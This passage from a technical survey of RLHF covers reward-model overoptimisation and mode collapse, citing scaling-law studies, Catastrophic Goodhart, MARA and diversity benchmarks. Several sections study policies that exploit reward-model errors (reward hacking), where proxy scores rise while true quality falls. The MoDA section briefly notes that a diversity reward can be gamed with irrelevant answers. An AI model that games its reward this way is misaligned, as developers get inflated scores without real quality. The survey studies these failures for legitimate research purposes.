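Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so a developer could have got the same quality by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, widening the gap between the two scores. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update. *Wasserstein Distributionally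 Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy moves without correcting the reward.

The same rise and fall appears with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using reward models that pick the better of two stories. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. They trained the policies with online DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the current policy's responses, and rated the policies with Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a score.

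In a comparison of two runs, the more accurate reward model led to a higher peak in the policy's gold rating but a worse final policy. Both runs used the same 4-billion-parameter reward model, but in one it had been trained to reason before choosing. With that training, it agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of test pairs, and the policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501. Without it, agreement was only 60.0%, and the policy finished at 542. Larger reward models generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

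Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that answer directly with ones that reason first. The direct models were less accurate on test pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they led to policies with higher peak ratings. The researchers trained the two kinds by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When they rated the policies with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive overall. These results still give developers a reason not to choose a reward model by its test accuracy alone.

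### Why noise alone does not reverse the gains

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Suppose each response's proxy score is its true quality $X$ plus noise $Z$ that is unrelated to quality. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

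where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of spread. If noise varies as much as quality does, responses with a score of 4 have an average quality of 2, and those with a score of 8 have an average quality of 4. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. More noise makes the line flatter without ever turning it downwards.

Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else explains the fall. They mostly attribute it to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which a higher score no longer reliably means higher quality. They associate noise with $\alpha$ and this loss of reliability with $\beta$. That would explain why $\beta$ shrank as reward models grew, and why developers sometimes retrain the reward model on fresh responses during training. But this is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment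 did not separate the two kinds of error.

### What heavy-tailed error changes

The argument about noise assumed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when extreme values are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Formally, $e^{tx}P(X>x)$ must grow without limit for every positive $t$. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

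Suppose a response from the reference model has a $1/x^3$ chance of scoring above $x$, so one response in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that copies the reference model, except that it gives such a response once in 1,000 times, raises the average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02 nats, because it behaves normally 99.9% of the time. If the chance of scoring above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, raising the average score by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

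Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward but almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no more true quality than it has. The KL penalty hardly affects these policies. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

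Training won't necessarily find such a policy. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and it will probably never sample a one-in-a-trillion response. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the 7-billion-parameter reward model Starling, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found no efficient exploit. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search couldn't cover every possible string, so heavier tails may exist among those it missed.

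If the error is light-tailed, it is less clear why the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and quality are related. Their result about light tails requires errors to be equally likely on good and bad responses, and those of real reward models don't seem to be. Nor are the errors in the invented example at the start of this section, where the reward model scores ordinary and good responses correctly but overrates bad ones by three points. No score in that example is above 2, so the tail is not heavy, but quality still collapses. Kwa and colleagues say more work is needed to find out why the largest errors tend to occur on bad responses.

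### DPO overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates replaced the gold score.

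Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With weak penalties, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest models were less prone to this decline, and with IPO they showed little or none.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't favour either formula.

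Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in the comparison data. DPO adjusts the relative probabilities of the responses in each comparison, but most possible responses appear in no comparison. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives them 50% each has the lowest possible training loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%, even if C is nonsense. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability onto responses absent from the data.

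The usual training measurements did not reveal the decline. With DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model ranked preferred responses above rejected ones had little or no correlation with its win rate. The training loss was no better at predicting win rate. To detect the decline, a developer has to sample responses from the model and have them judged.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

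Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

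$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term inside the brackets limits how selective the policy can be, and the second limits how much the developer can know. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. At best, the policy can choose the best of these, because the comparisons carry no information about any others. The best of $N$ normally distributed values is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

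Suppose $p$ is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons. The second term is then 7.6 nats, and a KL budget above that can't raise the limit on quality. With a million comparisons, the term is 9.9 nats, and the limit rises only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations. On this theory, developers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a budget that suits one dataset may be too large for a smaller one.

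Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gold score. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two, but one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. It also fitted well after the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, although $\log M$ then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

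The theory adds a role for data but does not replace the earlier laws. Its formula gives a limit that levels off, and it does not predict how far quality falls when a policy exploits errors in a real reward model. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted the reference model's responses instead of training a policy, and no people judged the results.

### Why no KL value is safe everywhere

The KL divergence at which overoptimisation begins depends partly on the optimisation method, which makes it hard to set one limit for every training run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. In the worked examples above, quality peaked at 4 nats for best-of-n and at 20 for reinforcement learning. A limit of 4 nats would have stopped the reinforcement learning run long before its peak, while a limit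 of 20 would have let best-of-n continue until quality fell below its starting level. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergences, the gold curves looked much more alike.

KL divergence rises with any change in behaviour, so a harmless change of style can use up the KL budget, while a small change in the wrong place can do serious damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates such damage with a small exact model with only a few possible outputs. The policy could adjust the starting distribution in only one direction or its opposite, and only up to a fixed limit. Two cases differed only in which outputs the reward model overrated. True reward rose from 0.31 to 0.60 at the limit when the overrated outputs were rare and poor, but fell to 0.04 under the same limit when the overrated output was already common.

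The task also matters because a response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens. A drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000. An average across prompts can also hide large drift on a few of them. An average of 5 nats could mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 500 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

Even the KL divergence calculated for best-of-n may be wrong. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual formula gives only an upper bound. It is accurate when every response is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long answers. But if a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, the true KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4 at n = 147.

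A small change in the reward model can also move the peak a long way. Under the reinforcement learning law with $\alpha=1$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7 if $\beta$ is 0.5, 20 if $\beta$ is 0.4 and 41 if $\beta$ is 0.35. Developers can find the peak in their own run by having people or an independent evaluator rate responses from several checkpoints, perhaps after a low-compute trial with best-of-n. They need to measure it again if they change the reward model, the training method or the prompts.

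## Why do a model's responses become narrow?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of mode collapse: the training objective, annotators' preference for familiar text, the tendency of reinforcement learning to strengthen answers that are already common, and the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Several of these can operate in the same model, and each suggests a different remedy. Researchers measured the variety of responses from two families of open models after each stage of training and found that most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

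### The best policy under the objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The padding example relied on a formula for the policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this policy is the best one, rearrange its formula to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

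$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, and the best policy is $\pi^*$. Dividing its probabilities for two responses removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher, the best policy gives that answer 88% of the time. If the gap is 0.5, it gives that answer over 99% of the time. If two answers have equal rewards, the policy keeps the reference model's odds, so a 70–30 split stays 70–30.

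In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's responses even when it works perfectly. With a weak penalty, tiny differences in reward produce huge differences in probability. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good jokes the same score, so the best policy would tell only one of them.

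Verifiable rewards avoid that problem because every correct answer earns the same reward. But training to the optimum then leaves a rare correct answer as unlikely, relative to a common one, as it was before training. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this, because $\beta$ drops out of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities when their rewards are equal.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which answer dominates. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues used two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as often. According to the ratio, the two should be equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy gave the lower-scoring answer more often at 0.15 and the higher-scoring one more often at 0.10. A different pair of answers would balance at a different value,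 so no single $\beta$ keeps all good answers likely.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability under the best policy. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor $z$, and gives every good response $y$ the reward

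$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the 70–30 example, the rarer answer gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log(70/30)$, or 0.085, which brings the split to 50–50.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the two versions of MARA got average scores of 1.45 and 1.60 on creative questions from a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 with GRPO. The number of distinct kinds of answer per prompt was 4.14 and 4.62, against 3.96 with GRPO, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so these gains are uncertain. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning showed no improvement over GRPO. MARA also discards the reward model's ranking of responses above the threshold, which loses useful information if that ranking is accurate.

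### When annotators disagree

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same formula to divided opinions. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, a reward model that fits their choices has a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the best policy's odds are

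$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An 80–20 preference gives odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. A 55–45 preference becomes 88–12. The policy would reproduce the original split only if $\beta$ were 1, and Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

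Amplifying the majority preference is harmful if people disagree because their values differ, as they might over the best way to reduce income inequality, but it can be useful if the minority labels are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset in which raters disagree about 37% of the time, and they accept that much of this disagreement may be random noise.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the narrowing, although a stronger penalty makes the best policy less extreme. Their complaint is that a developer who raises $\beta$ for the sake of variety also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two effects separate coefficients:

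$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives responses that are improbable under the reference model. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives the usual objective. In the two-answer example, setting $\alpha$ to 1 keeps an 80–20 preference at 80–20.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. After ordinary DPO, the model often gave the doctor the same name and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token, made the stories more varied but filled some with nonsense words. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$ increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage. They also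 report higher accuracy on difficult maths problems when the model could make several attempts.

These results don't show that the model represents minority views in proportion. Quality fell at high values of $\alpha$, and the method worked best between the usual setting and the proportional one. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the formula still turns an 80–20 preference into a probability of more than 99.9% for the majority's choice.

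### Annotators who prefer familiar text

The ratio for equal rewards assumes that equally good answers get equal scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+w\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the bias, and a base model's log-probability for a response stands in for how typical it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

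$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+w/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $w$ exaggerates the reference model's existing biases. If $w$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a 70–30 split between equally good answers becomes 84–16. If $w$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more common answer's share rises above 99%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $w$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

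This is good evidence that annotators rate predictable text more highly, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Developers also can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how far a policy will narrow, because the estimate uses the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

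Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. Across poems, stories and jokes, measured diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. Larger models benefited more. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

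Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. In a study with human raters, 1 meant that two responses were very similar and 4 meant very dissimilar:

| Task | One response per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers in one list. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the list prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

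### Common answers that become more common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how a policy changes during training instead of where it should end up. They simplify the policy to a direct choice among complete answers and suppose that training maximises average reward alone. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. They prove that

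$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The size of an answer's update depends on its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the more common one therefore gets a larger boost and becomes even more common.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. According to this equation, by the time accuracy reaches 99%, the policy gives A 88% of the time and B 11%. A is then about eight times as likely as B, up from twice as likely at the start. Under the KL-regularised optimum, A would still be twice as likely as B.

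This feedback does not occur when every answer earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the equation predicts no change. The feedback slows as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, because the advantages of the correct answers shrink towards zero.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which the algorithm estimates from a group of samples. If A appears six times in a group of eight and B twice, and both are correct, each A receives a reward of 1.33 and each B receives 4. Under this rule, training no longer pushes the policy to change once its probabilities are proportional to the original rewards, so two equally good answers end up equally likely.

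Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, whereas the scaled version covered all four. The scaled version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In a four-dimensional version of the task, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The researchers also report less collapse on a language-model reasoning benchmark and in molecule design, where performance was at least as good as before.

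Applying the method to RLHF would be harder. Making probabilities proportional to reward requires a meaningful zero, and a reward model's scores don't have one. With scores of 1 and 0.5, the better answer would be twice as likely as the other. Adding ten points to both scores would make the two almost equally likely, even though the predicted preferences stay the same. Repeated answers are also harder to count when they are essays rather than numbers, because two essays are almost never identical.

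### An experiment with two equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. No annotators took part, so a preference for familiar text could not have affected the reward. Both correct answers also earned the same reward, so there was no gap between them for training to amplify.

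The model still collapsed to a single answer in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several penalty strengths and random seeds. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

The formula for the best policy doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that training preserves the base model's odds between the two answers, so it allows near-total collapse onto 1 only if the base model already answered 1 almost every time. It also can't explain runs that settled on 2. Feedback of the kind that Sinha and colleagues describe, combined with chance differences in which answers each run samples, fits the collapse better. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reached a similar conclusion about GRPO without a KL penalty. The formula is still useful, because MARA, which GX-Chen and colleagues derived from it, kept both answers in many runs, with near-equal shares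 and no loss of accuracy.

### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability under the best policy. A minority answer with a probability of 0.0001% counts as having survived, even though a user who asks the question 100 times will almost certainly never see it. The proof therefore only seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who start from the same formula.

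Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty only counteracts a collapse caused by maximising average reward, while Slocum and colleagues say the penalty is the cause. They differ mostly because they measure the policy against different baselines. A policy trained with a penalty has a more varied optimum than one trained to maximise reward alone, but it may still be far narrower than the opinions of the people who supplied the comparisons.

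Researchers disagree more about the type of penalty. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalises a policy that stops producing responses the reference model often produces. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL contributes to the loss of diversity in training with verifiable rewards, and that a better choice of divergence can help to preserve it.

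GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that a change of divergence is enough. They derive the best policy under a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have the same reward, their odds again match the reference model's. In the experiment with 1 and 2, ordinary training produced less varied answers than MARA under both kinds of penalty. But that is one small task with two correct outputs, and it doesn't rule out a benefit on the harder reasoning problems that Li and colleagues have in mind.

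### Losses before preference training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. The developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from three training paths:

- Think began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
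- Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. It had another round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources, and then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including maths, summaries and stories. They removed the reasoning and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The Instruct figure for fine-tuning covers both rounds.

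| Path | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both paths that used it. DPO removed much more from Instruct than from Think, apparently because Think had little left to lose. Zhang and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning caused the larger loss in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter family, when they asked for poems directly. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. A bias in preference comparisons may explain the second drop, but it can't explain the first, because supervised fine-tuning uses no comparisons.

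Karouzos and colleagues believe Think narrowed so sharply because it imitated only two teachers. Consistent with this, Instruct's extra round of fine-tuning on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. But the Instruct data also lacked reasoning, and the model had already been through Think's fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data. The researchers therefore claim only that the pattern of loss varies with the data.

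Think models reason before answering, which might have led them to the same answer each time. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models answered directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but diversity barely changed, apart from small increases on stories and on one instruction-following test. This ruled out the reasoning step as the cause, so the narrowing was in the trained weights.

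Chat templates, the fixed markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins, may also narrow responses. Zhang and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) that links templates to lower diversity. The test with empty reasoning sections doesn't address this possibility, because it removed the reasoning but kept the rest of the format.

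RL-Zero's results count against any claim that reinforcement learning quickly collapses a model's diversity on every task. It was trained without a KL penalty, yet it kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity. The theories, however, describe long training on the rewarded task, and many of the 15 tasks had little to do with RL-Zero's rewards. On stories, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only half the time. Think and Instruct kept well under half of that variety, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. When rewards did match the task, the loss of diversity could be severe. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning.

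Some of the narrowing also came from the removal of wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test and about 60% on maths, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

As a remedy, Karouzos and colleagues propose taking supervised fine-tuning examples from many different models. They haven't tested this directly, and their results suggest it may not be enough. Instruct had broader data and lost less diversity at first, but it ended up slightly less diverse than Think.

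### Training a model to answer in several ways

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method that rewards variety directly, whatever caused the narrowing. Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA) gives one model six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 1". The model answers the same prompt in each role, and the algorithm measures how much each answer differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Answers that differ more receive higher rewards, so the model learns to respond differently in each role.

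A reward for being different is easy to hack, because an irrelevant answer is usually very different from the others. MoDA therefore scores five responses from the original model to the same prompt and uses the scores to set a minimum quality. An answer below that level earns nothing for being different. Further penalties discourage other tricks, including switching languages, writing too much and mentioning the role number.

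The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with this method and asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. It named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. They then compared MoDA with DivPO, a version of DPO that favours responses that are both good and unusual. MoDA had a diversity score of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model. Its average accuracy on general tests was 7.0 percentage points higher than DivPO's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's.

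The diversity score is less independent of the training reward than the count of shades is. Both the score and the reward measure distances between numerical representations of sentences, so MoDA may have scored higher partly by learning what that kind of measure favours. The added variety also depends on the developer including a role in the prompt. Without one, the model gives its standard kind of response, which suits a question about Einstein's birthday but leaves its poems as narrow as before.

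## How can the narrowing be measured?

A model can be narrow in two ways. It may give almost the same answer every time to a repeated prompt, or answer many different prompts in the same style. Suppose a model asked to name a bakery always suggests "The Leeds Loaf" for Leeds and "The Bath Loaf" for Bath. Asking about Leeds 16 times produces the same name each time, while asking once about each of 16 towns produces 16 different names that follow one pattern.

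Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both per-input and across-input diversity. Earlier studies that found less varied output after RLHF had relied on simple measures of word overlap. Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 summaries and averaged the 500 scores. For across-input diversity, they took one summary of each post and scored those 500 as a single set.

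The PPO model had much lower per-input diversity than the fine-tuned model, in both wording and meaning. Its across-input diversity was only slightly lower, which the researchers took as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the prompt. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries caused no such drop, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety among models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, did not work on longer answers, so the result is weak evidence that variety survived.

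### Wording and meaning

The simplest measures divide the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of responses by the total number of n-grams. Ten copies of a slogan with six different words contain 60 words but only six different ones, so they score 0.1 on single words. Ten slogans with no repeated words score 1. Long responses score lower than short ones even if they are just as varied, because words such as "the" keep recurring. Kirk and colleagues corrected for length by comparing the number of different n-grams with the number expected in random text of the same length.

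Even with the correction, an n-gram score counts paraphrases as different. "Your order has shipped" and "We've sent the package" have no words in common but mean the same thing to a customer. In the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues found that the corrected n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while a score based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only wording would have concluded that the stories had become far more varied.

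Meaning-based scores usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of responses. But embeddings also reflect the topic, so "You should sell the house" and "You should not sell the house" may have similar embeddings.

Other measures use a classifier to detect whether one response implies or contradicts another, and they count contradictions as variety. They pick up the conflicting advice about the house, but they also give higher scores to a model that is merely inconsistent. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think model's reasoning, its contradiction-based score on school maths problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87. The researchers concluded that the model was giving more varied wrong answers.

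### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different responses a model gives, such as how many different jokes it tells when a user asks for several. It groups responses, treating two as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The same story with new character names therefore doesn't count as a different response. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 100 from the researchers and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations.

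The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of responses to train a classifier, which agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 new pairs. To sort responses, the program compares each one with a single member of each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Errors accumulate across these comparisons. If the classifier made independent mistakes on 20% of them, ten interchangeable responses would form two groups on average, and ten completely different ones would form only 5.5. The real errors can't be that evenly spread, because some models scored below 2 or above 6, but small differences in the count still call for caution.

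The researchers tested 20 models, sampling ten responses per prompt at temperature 1. The table shows the average number of distinct responses for six of them, along with a utility score that also accounts for quality.

| Model | Distinct responses (of 10) | Utility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
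| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct responses of any model, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because many of its responses were poor. Utility assumes that a user who has seen one response asks for another with probability $p$, which the researchers set at 0.8:

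$$U=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=p^{\,i-1}$$

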